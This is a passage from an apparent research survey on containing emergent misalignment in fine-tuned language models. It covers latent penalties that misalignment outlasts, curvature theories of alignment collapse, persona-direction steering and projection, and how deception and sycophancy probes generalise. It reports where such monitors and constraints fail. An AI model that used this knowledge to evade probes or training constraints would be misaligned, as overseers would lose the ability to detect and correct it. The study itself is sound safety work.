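The trait reaches 18% of the target at time 5 and 86% at time 50, and the penalty is zero throughout. The constraint would therefore look successful if it were checked after a short run. The trait takes longer to return when the alternative route is weaker, and it returns only if the task still rewards it. In BLOCK-EM, the final training loss was slightly higher with the penalty than without it, so some of that reward probably remained.

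Late misalignment can also occur without a constraint. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints while training models on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of seven such runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and gave up at most 10% of task performance. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared earlier, at about 39% of task progress, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned.

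Bad financial advice probably resembles bad medical advice in this respect, since training on it without a penalty misaligned 40% of answers within one epoch. If so, BLOCK-EM created a period in training when the model had learned the task but not yet acquired the trait, rather than only delaying a trait that would have appeared late anyway. Early stopping then becomes useful on data where it otherwise would not be, though the developer still has to find out when that period ends.

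### Where did the trait come back from?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The autoencoder's latents might have changed meaning as the model changed, so that the penalty acted on the wrong features. The 20 latents might not cover every direction in layer 20 that produces misalignment. Or the later layers, which receive no gradient from a penalty at layer 20, might have learned to produce the trait by themselves.

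The evidence against feature drift is that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately after two epochs. This evidence is weak, as the paper acknowledges by calling it a lightweight check, because the latents could still describe the activations even if some of them now affected behaviour differently. Steering the misaligned model along the original 20 latents would test for such a change more directly.

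The evidence on the later layers is better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier layers, and misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes to the later layers, although such changes might contribute when those layers are trained too.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it runs. For each new token of an answer, they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activation with the one the original model produced for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights were not enough to produce the trait without the misaligned model's own layer-20 activations.

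In another patching experiment, they replaced activations one layer at a time, only on the prompt tokens. Patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. This also suggests that the source is early in the network, but they treat it as weak evidence because they didn't patch activations while the model generated its answers.

Neither experiment shows which directions at layer 20 carry the signal. Patching replaces the entire activation, so it would remove misalignment whether the signal came from directions the constraint doesn't cover or from latents whose meaning had changed.

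A second search for latents in the misaligned model found a new set of 20 that could also cause and reduce misalignment. The new latents averaged 14% on a combined score for both effects, compared with 24% for the original set. When the long training runs were repeated with a larger set of 100 latents from both searches, misalignment was consistently lower, but it still returned.

This supports Ustaomeroglu and Qu's preferred explanation, that the original set was too small. It is less clear that the trait returned through the newly found latents, because a set of 100 latents covers more of layer 20 than a set of 20, wherever the additional ones come from. In their one-epoch comparisons, the size of the set mattered much more than which model had supplied the latents. The right control for the long runs would be a set of 100 latents chosen without the second search.

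They inferred that the blocked latents had stayed suppressed because the penalty was near zero when they tracked it through training. But the penalty measures those latents only on answers about finance. The same 20 latents could be inactive there and active in answers to questions about power or deception, as in the last section's example of a gated change. Their three explanations leave out this possibility. The second search found promising new latents on prompts of that kind, which gives some additional support to the explanation based on uncovered directions. Measuring the original 20 on the evaluation prompts would show whether they were active too.

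### Curvature and the Alignment Instability Condition

A more general account of why protection might wear off comes from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. It concerns directions in the space of weights and uses Fisher information, introduced in the last section, in the form of a matrix $F$. They compute it on examples of the behaviour to be protected, such as refusals. If fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+\Delta$, the harm to that behaviour, measured as a KL divergence, is approximately

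$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta .$$

Training on harmless data often weakens refusals, which chance alone would not explain if only $d$ of the $n$ directions in weight space affect refusals much. A random update would have about $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions, a tiny fraction in a model with billions of weights. Springer and colleagues propose that training can start out avoiding the sensitive directions and later move the weights along them.

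Their *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts. A few eigenvectors of $F$ must account for nearly all of the sensitivity. The fine-tuning gradient $g$ must start with almost no component in the span of those eigenvectors, which they write as $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$, with $P$ the projection onto the span. The gradient must also turn towards the span as the weights move:

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P\,Hg\rVert\ge\gamma ,$$

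where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

The product $Hg$ appears because they model training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The weights then have velocity $\dot\theta=-g$. Differentiating again gives the acceleration, $\ddot\theta=-H\dot\theta=Hg$, so after a short time $t$

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

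The first term has almost no sensitive component, while the second has one of size at least $\gamma t^2/2$ in the units set by $F$. Harm grows with the square of this component, so it should grow in proportion to $\gamma^2t^4$. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, and a fine-tuning loss of $-x-xy$. The initial gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the first step changes only $x$. Once $x$ is positive, increasing $y$ also lowers the loss, and $y$ grows roughly as $t^2/2$, where $t$ is training time. If the harm is $\tfrac12y^2$, it grows roughly as $t^4/8$.

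The proof of the general law has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the lower bound can be negative exactly where the law is supposed to apply. The gap matters, because the law can fail even when all three conditions hold. Keep the same fine-tuning loss, but let the harm be

$$\tfrac12\left(y-\tfrac12x^2\right)^2 .$$

At the starting point, this model is also sensitive only to $y$. During training, however, $y$ and $\tfrac12x^2$ both grow as about $t^2/2$ and nearly cancel, so the harm is only $t^8/128$. Such close cancellation is unusual, so growth of order $t^4$ may still be common, but the three conditions don't guarantee it.

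### Does the curvature argument apply to projected training?

If a developer removes the component in a fixed subspace from every weight update, the weights never change in that subspace, whatever the curvature of the loss. Such a projection can fail only if the sensitive directions move or if it missed some of them at the start. Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and gradient filters protect a model only temporarily, because curvature steers training back into the sensitive directions, but their theorem describes gradient flow without a projection.

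The two-weight model shows both outcomes. The fixed projection in the table removes $y$ from every step, while the updated projection recalculates the sensitive direction as the weights change.

| Harm function | No projection | Fixed projection | Updated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12y^2$ (sensitive direction stays put) | $t^4/8$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12(y-\tfrac12x^2)^2$ (sensitive direction turns) | $t^8/128$ | $t^4/8$ | 0 |

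With the second harm function, the sensitive direction at the point $(x,y)$ is $(-x,1)$, which turns away from the $y$-axis as $x$ grows. The fixed projection still blocks changes in $y$, but changes in $x$ cause the harm. It does worse than no projection, because it prevents the change in $y$ that would have offset the change in $x$.

Springer and colleagues consider a moving subspace in an appendix. They limit how far it can turn for a given change in the weights and show that, if it turns slowly enough, the drift they predict still occurs. But this analysis again concerns training without a projection, so it doesn't show whether the subspace turns fast enough to make a projection fail. Elsewhere they accept that a projection could keep working if it tracked the subspace continuously. The method described earlier that recomputes a safety gradient at every step already does something similar.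 Sensitive directions may well move in practice, since Du and colleagues saw the refusal direction drift during fine-tuning, although theirs is a direction in the activations.

The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 safe answers and compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 coordinates. The Fisher matrix's eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the low-rank condition requires. Some of that drop is guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

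They then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tune by putting the compressed weight change into $\Delta^\top F\Delta$. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for harmless data. The score did not detect the harm from one set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions, which other researchers had selected because they damage safety. Fine-tuning on that set raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5.

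With LoRA, the score did not track harm, even though harm in the Llama model varied widely, from 1.10 after training on mathematics to 4.71 after risky financial advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes the model's main directions, or that a score without second derivatives does not capture the curvature effect. They found that the second derivatives required too much computation, so the curvature condition itself remains untested. They also claim that the score can assess risk before fine-tuning, but its definition requires the finished weight update.

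### Low-rank and full fine-tuning take different routes

Drake and Eberstadt provide independent evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with each method, using the same starting weights and plain text template. They tested the models on the eight questions from Betley's group. As a control, they trained on secure answers to the same coding requests.

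With rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the version without instruction tuning, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. These rates are low, but the difference held across four training seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment when the learning rate was changed or training ran for up to three epochs.

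LoRA and full fine-tuning also produced different internal changes. On insecure code, LoRA moved the activations towards the persona direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away from it (cosine -0.10). Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away, so the movement away is a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model, not a response to harmful data. The share of the weight update's size that lay along the persona direction was 3.7 times the chance level for LoRA and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

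A constraint on the persona direction would therefore block an important route to misalignment in LoRA but little in full fine-tuning, at least for insecure code. Bad medical advice is different because even full fine-tuning on it produces broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest components of that weight update, misalignment increased steadily with the number of components they kept, so the trait is spread over many components and is harder to contain by blocking a few.

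### Why steering away from a trait can strengthen it

In the last section's steering experiment, pushing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice roughly doubled its misalignment. The effect grew with steering strength. In the first seed, misalignment was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4.

Projecting the persona out had the opposite effect, but in different experiments. The projection mentioned earlier, which roughly halved misalignment, was applied while a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on bad medical advice generated answers. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the misalignment rate to 3.1% but made the answers somewhat less coherent. Removing the persona direction found with insecure code did not help, so the projection had to use the model's own direction. When Drake and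 Eberstadt applied projection during training, they used insecure code and LoRA. They never compared steering and projection on the same model and data, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the experiments.

The compensation that Drake and Eberstadt propose is still a good reason to expect opposite results. Suppose the task loss is lowest when later layers receive a component of 3 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4, training pushes the weights to produce 7, and they still produce 7 when the steering is switched off. Stronger steering leaves a larger excess, which fits the rise from strength 2 to strength 4.

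A projection creates no pressure to build up such an excess during training. BLOCK-EM's penalty also avoids the rebound, because later layers receive the activations unaltered, with no missing amount to restore. But both methods leave other directions unconstrained, and the trait can still return through those during training.

If compensation is the right explanation for the steering result, leaving the steering on during evaluation should bring misalignment back down to roughly 24%.

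## Do directions estimated on one set of prompts work in new contexts?

Every constraint on a trait direction depends on an estimate of that direction from a particular set of prompts and responses. If the trait corresponds to a different direction in another context, a fine-tuned network can satisfy the constraint exactly and still acquire the trait.

Researchers have tried using estimated directions in new contexts to detect a trait, to steer the model towards or away from it, and to contain it by removing the direction during training. A direction that works for one of these purposes may fail for another, and containment needs the most accurate estimate.

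### What a difference of means picks up

Suppose a developer takes the mean activation on reckless answers to medical questions and subtracts the mean on careful answers to the same questions. The result is roughly

$$\hat v = t + c + n,$$

where $t$ is the difference that recklessness makes in every context, $c$ is the difference it makes only in this one, and $n$ is sampling noise. Using the same questions on both sides cancels the topic itself, but not the form the trait takes within it. A reckless doctor recommends large doses and a reckless financial adviser recommends large loans, so the medical estimate includes something about doses. Format, tone and length also enter $c$ if they differ between the two sets of answers.

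More data of the same kind reduces only the noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to the true difference $d=t+c$, so with $N$ pairs of answers the cosine between the estimate and $d$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/(N\lVert d\rVert^2)}},$$

where $s$ is the typical distance between a single pair's difference and $d$. If 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.9, 400 pairs give 0.97.

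In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared vectors estimated from small random samples with a vector estimated from all 500 pairs, for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the agreement a little, but a few hundred pairs seem to be enough to make the sampling noise small.

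The context term can be much larger. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. Some formats included the answer, some included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Each vector used 250 examples, and repeated estimates from that many examples in a single format had cosines above 0.99. The format must therefore account for nearly all of the disagreement.

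Retraining the model changes the direction too. Drake and Eberstadt estimated persona directions from as few as 38 misaligned responses, and estimates from two halves of the responses agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98. When they retrained the insecure-code model with different random seeds, the new directions had pairwise cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84. Resampling responses from one model therefore greatly underestimates the error in a direction that a developer plans to use on the next fine-tune.

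### How close does the estimate have to be?

Let $v$ be the estimated direction and $w$ the direction that carries the trait in the new context, both of length one, with cosine $\rho=v\cdot w$. Projecting $v$ out of $w$ leaves

$$w-\rho v,\qquad \lVert w-\rho v\rVert=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

If the cosine $\rho$ between the estimated direction and $w$ is 0.5, projecting out the estimated direction leaves 87% of the length of $w$. The component along $w$, which matters if later layers respond to $w$, falls from 1 to $1-\rho^2$, or 75%.

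The same cosine is less of a problem for detection and steering. When the trait moves an activation by one unit along $w$, a monitor that measures activations along $v$ records a change of $\rho$. Adding one unit of $v$ to steer the model moves the activation by $\rho$ along $w$.

| Cosine between $v$ and $w$ | Change recorded by a monitor, or movement from steering | Component along $w$ left by projection | Length left by projection |
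|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

If the cosine between $v$ and $w$ is 0.5, a monitor still works as long as half the usual signal stands out from the variation among harmless prompts. A developer using steering can double the strength to compensate, although this also moves the activations 1.73 times as far perpendicular to $w$ as along it. A projection can't be strengthened this way because it already removes everything along $v$.

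Training makes the problem worse. If the task rewards movement along $w$, gradient descent can learn a change along $w-\rho v$, which the projection doesn't remove. At a cosine of 0.5, this change needs to be only 15% longer than one along $w$ to have the same effect on later layers, and the effect remains when the developer switches the projection off. At a cosine of 0.95, it has to be 3.2 times as long, which may considerably slow the learning of the trait but doesn't rule it out. Removing a subspace with several directions helps, because $\rho^2$ then becomes the share of $w$'s squared length that lies anywhere in the subspace.

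### Detecting a trait in new data

Most tests of detection use a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by its component along a learned direction. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied deception probes in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile when the distribution changed. Training them on text in varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983, at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. The decomposition above predicts this improvement, because the context terms from different styles partly cancel while the shared term accumulates.

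Covering different kinds of deception is harder. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second number is an upper limit because they matched probes to types after seeing the results, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type in advance could reach it. The instruction pair used to build a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance.

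A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy may also fail to detect another. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and tested each probe on the other datasets. They used Llama 3.2 3B and repeated the work on an 8B model. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within a group but poorly between groups. Three of the five sycophancy datasets come from one benchmark, so the groups may partly reflect how researchers built the data. The sycophancy test sets are also small, with 22 to 40 examples each.

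Mahadik and Skapars improved transfer between datasets by training probes on only three directions in the model's activations. To find these directions, they had the model answer questions as characters such as a flatterer, a yes-man, a critic and a sceptic, averaged the activations for each character, and took the three main directions along which the characters differed. Performance rose for most pairs of different datasets, especially those where ordinary probes had done worst, but sometimes fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The restriction probably removes cues specific to one dataset, which help a probe on that dataset but hurt its performance on others.

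*Telling FIBS* (2026) instead uses a broad set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. About three quarters of them extend existing datasets with a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The paper reports that the resulting probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model doesn't put into words.

Probes can transfer well between datasets without having found the same direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on the preferences of one persona in Gemma 3 27B also predicted those of other personas. Yet the weight vectors of probes trained on different personas were only weakly aligned, and the one for a "slacker" persona was nearly perpendicular to all the rest.

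This can happen because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, independently. The probes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but their scores both depend mostly on the first axis and have a correlation of

$$\frac{100-1}{100+1}=0.98 .$$

Projecting out the first probe's direction wouldn't change the second probe's score. A direction that is excellent for detection can therefore be useless for containment, even on the same data.

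Long conversations cause a different problem, because a model's normal activation along a direction can shift. *The Assistant Axis* tracked Qwen 3 32B through conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 playing the user in 100 conversations for each subject. In coding and writing conversations, the model's activations stayed within the usual range for an assistant. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they drifted far towards the other end of the axis. The direction may still have the same meaning at turn 15, but a threshold set on single questions could flag an entire type of conversation.

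### Steering the model in new contexts

Tan and colleagues (2024) found early on that the effects of steering vectors depended heavily on the dataset, that some behaviours hardly responded, and that the vectors often generalized poorly when the prompt changed. Both Braun papers build on this work.

The seven-format experiment gave a more mixed result. Vectors from every format shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and no format was clearly better. But about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun and colleagues could predict which behaviours would respond by checking how closely the differences for individual examples lined up with their mean. Steering worked poorly when these differences pointed in many directions.

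Two vectors with a cosine as low as 0.07 could have the same steering effect, because each can have a cosine of 0.73 with a third direction midway between them, and steering with either would move the model along that direction. Projecting one of them out would still leave 99.8% of the other's length, so agreement in steering is weak evidence that a constraint on one would also restrict the other.

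*Steering off Course* (2025) found that three other popular methods are extremely brittle across models and tasks. This finding is less relevant to traits, because the methods tested include function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a particular task.

Steering across domains has worked more consistently for broad misalignment. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) took the difference between mean activations on unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions. Adding this difference to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct produced unsafe advice in four other domains as well. The effect was strongest at a middle layer and often small at early or late ones, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

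In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a model fine-tuned on insecure code, using the same coding requests for both. Steering with the resulting vector made Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. But the tests consist of harmful requests that the model should refuse, and they cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the vector weakens refusals in many domains than that it represents a misaligned persona.

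Nadaf tested the persona subspace on ordinary questions. Adding it to the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct raised misalignment from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the strength increased, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Because the subspace came from system prompts alone, this is strong evidence that it steers the model on prompts very different from those used to find it.

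### Moving a direction to another model

A direction estimated in one model can also steer a related one. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona direction in one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B checkpoint and added it to another checkpoint that shared only its pretraining. Across three training seeds, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned with this direction added, compared with about 1.1% with random directions of the same size. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

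The effect is small but appears specific to the persona direction. In the largest run, with 2,000 answers, the misalignment rate was 3.55% with the persona direction and 0.55% without steering. A sentiment direction of the same size gave 0.38% in a smaller run. Misaligned answers appeared on all eight questions. But more than a quarter of the answers under the persona direction were incoherent, so the injection was strong enough to disturb the model in other ways. The transplant shows that the direction keeps some of its effect in another model, but not that it closely matches that model's own persona direction.

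*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares checkpoints further apart in training. In OLMo-3, persona vectors formed after about 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors steered the finished instruction-tuned model, though vectors from later checkpoints had stronger effects.

Developers would especially like a direction estimated on a trusted model to keep working after an untrusted fine-tune. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) estimated an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 50 scenarios in which an assistant either admits or conceals a mistake. They then applied it to a version of the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. That fine-tuning had lowered honesty on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with one method and 74.6%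 with another.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't rotate the honesty direction. Successful steering can't establish this, because a direction with a cosine of only 0.5 to the fine-tuned model's honesty direction would still work if the push were strong enough. The 79.4% method uses a strong push, moving the activation of any token on the dishonest side of a boundary to a fixed target on the honest side. It also raised the original model's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% in a separate experiment, so it seems to make either model more honest instead of undoing the damage from fine-tuning. Comparing honesty directions estimated separately in the two models would test for rotation.

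The honesty direction also transferred to other settings. In the deception game Among Us, steering only the impostors with it raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the stronger method. Honesty steering also kept working over five-turn conversations, and steering with a separate compassion direction worked over ten turns. Both conversation tests kept the steering on throughout, so they don't show whether its effects would last after it was turned off.

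The boundary transferred less well than the direction. On Llama, activations from ordinary benchmark questions often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the stronger method changed harmless answers and made the model less capable. As with the drift in therapy conversations, the usual level along a direction changes with the context.

In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues studied the directions for many personality traits together, including the Big Five, the Dark Triad, evil and sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions stayed very stable after harmful fine-tuning. That alone doesn't show that the directions stayed in place, because rotating them all together would preserve their arrangement. But vectors from the original instruction-tuned model also regulated misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which would be unlikely if the whole arrangement had rotated.

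### Do different domains share a subspace?

Containment depends on how much of the trait lies inside the estimated directions, so direct measurements of overlap are more relevant to it than steering results. Nadaf's persona subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code, described earlier, overlapped by 0.513 on average. For two of these four-dimensional subspaces, with orthonormal bases $U_a$ and $U_b$, the overlap is

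$$\frac14\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is the average share of a direction's squared length in one subspace that also lies in the other. The six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545.

The average overlap is 657 times the chance level, but projecting out the subspace from one domain would still leave about 49% of the squared length of a typical direction from another, or 70% of its length. Pooling the domains covers much more. Nadaf's combined subspace contains 89 to 94% of each domain's own subspace, though the pool includes the domain being checked. Building the combined subspace from three domains and checking it on the fourth would give a fairer estimate.

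High overlap can also come from something other than the trait. Nadaf built subspaces for writing style in the same way, and these overlapped across domains by 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did. That makes sense, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code. A more useful check is the overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace. It was 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly distinct from style, but not entirely.

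Drake and Eberstadt found much lower cosines between directions estimated from misaligned answers after four different fine-tunes. They first whitened the activations, rescaling the space so that every direction had equal variance. The cosine between the insecure-code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. For finance and sports, whitening lowered the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04.

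Nadaf, by contrast, found a sharing score of 0.90 between the activation shifts in three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found whitened cosines of at most 0.12 for the same three kinds of data. But they compared misaligned answers with aligned ones, while Nadaf compared each fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, so Nadaf's shifts also include any other changes the fine-tunes had in common. Nadaf also used a smaller model and low-rank adapters. The high score therefore isn't strong evidence that a single misalignment direction would work in all three models.

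Neither the whitened nor the unwhitened cosine is ideal for predicting what a projection will do. A projection acts on the ordinary activations, so the unwhitened cosine determines how much length it removes. But some of that length may come from high-variance directions that have little to do with the trait. Only measuring behaviour can show how much the removed part matters.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice and measured how this shifted the activation at the last token of each training and evaluation prompt. They then tried to reconstruct each evaluation shift from the average training shift and the 128 main directions in which the training shifts varied. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real shifts.

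A constraint that removed all of those directions could still leave up to 44 to 71% of the length of an evaluation shift. The directions reconstructed shifts better for prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. Low overlap is therefore a plausible warning sign that a constraint covers a prompt poorly. However, the evidence is purely geometric, because the shifts include every effect of fine-tuning. The relationship was also much weaker when the researchers averaged over all the prompt tokens.

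Behaviour in different domains is closely linked too. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with many different settings and compared the rate of a trait in the training domain, $p_{\text{train}}$, with its rate in a new domain, $p_{\text{new}}$. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. When they predicted a model that they had left out of the fit, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Sycophancy was almost as common in new domains as in the training domain. A regular relationship like this suggests that the domains share some of the machinery for the trait, but it doesn't identify which directions a constraint would need to cover.

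### Removing the direction

A feature can be good at producing a trait without being necessary for it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models along single SAE latents. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one latent made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But how strongly a latent caused misalignment didn't predict how well subtracting it would realign a misaligned model. Subtracting the strongest latents in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to realign the medical, legal and security fine-tunes, while subtracting some other latents reduced misalignment to around 1%.

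Vetter and colleagues also found that the latents whose activity changed most during fine-tuning were not the best for steering. Detection, steering and suppression therefore identified different latents within the same models.

The geometry may also explain why removing the insecure-code persona direction didn't help Drake and Eberstadt's medical-advice model. The insecure-code and medical-advice directions were the most similar of the six pairs, but with a cosine of 0.27, removing one would still leave 93% of the trait's component in place. The cosine may be higher in ordinary activation space.

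Aneja and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the other removal experiments. Misalignment rose above 40% when they removed the evil direction, or a related one separating good from bad social behaviour, and fell below 3% when they strengthened these directions. By contrast, Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt both saw misalignment fall when they removed persona directions from misaligned models.

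One possible explanation is that projection sets a component to zero, which may not be its normal value. Suppose ordinary answers have a component of 10 along a direction that points towards good behaviour, and misaligned answers have a component of 4. Projection sets both to 0, which is further from the ordinary value than 4 is. Projection would help if ordinary answers had a component near 0. A constraint that keeps the component at its original value, as ProCon does, avoids this problem but still needs the right direction.

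The best evidence for containment comes from two training-time constraints described earlier. BLOCK-EM's latents worked outside the domain they came from, at least for one epoch. Nadaf's projection also worked, which shows that a direction estimated from a prompted persona can apply to a persona that training would otherwise have produced.

Nadaf's test was easier in one respect, because the persona prompts covered finance and sports, the subjects of the two harmful fine-tunes. The overlap between domains was only 0.513, so a subspace estimated from medicine alone might leave enough of the financial persona for training to use. Nadaf could test this by estimating the subspace without financial prompts and then repeating the fine-tune on financial advice.

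## Which kind of constraint contains a trait best in direct comparisons?

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one kind of constraint, but a few studies have compared several kinds on the same model and data. In these comparisons, penalties on the output probabilities usually contained a trait better than constraints on the weights, though the model sometimes learned its intended task less well.

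### Seven methods and two traits

*Selective Generalization*, a July 2025 post by Ariana Azarbal and four colleagues, compares the widest range of methods. They gave every method a small amount of alignment data (examples of good behaviour) as the reference set. This set was less than a quarter the size of the training data, and they deliberately left out many contexts in which the trait might appear. In the table, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary loss on the alignment data and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is its gradient.

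| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mixed data | Minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ |
| KL penalty | Minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta,p_{\theta_0})$, with the divergence computed on the alignment data |
| Representation constraint | Penalize the mean squared change in activations on the alignment data, at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Remove from each task gradient its component along $g_{\text{ref}}$ |
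| Safe LoRA | Project the LoRA update onto a subspace taken from the weight difference between the aligned model and its base model |
| O-LoRA | Train separate adapters on the task and the alignment data, and penalize overlap between their subspaces |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Add $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y^+)-m(y^-)]\big)$ for pairs of answers to the same prompt |

In the DPO loss, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ is the worse one. $m(y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the answer $y$.

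Azarbal's group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the misbehaviour to medicine. For alignment data, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They measured task performance by how often the model gave bad medical advice, and alignment by how often it gave good answers to the general questions from Betley's group. A judge model scored each answer out of 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower.

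Every method traded learning the medical task against staying aligned on general questions. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two. Safe LoRA did worse, and O-LoRA did so badly that the plots omit it. Simply mixing in the alignment data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving those examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

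The KL penalty and mixed training used the same prompts, so the KL penalty probably did so much better because it trains the model to match a different target. Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token, $p$ the current ones, and $e_y$ the distribution that puts all its weight on the token $y$ in the alignment data. The gradient with respect to the logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities) is $p-e_y$ for the ordinary loss and $p-p_0$ for $D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\Vert\,p)$, the simpler direction of the divergence.

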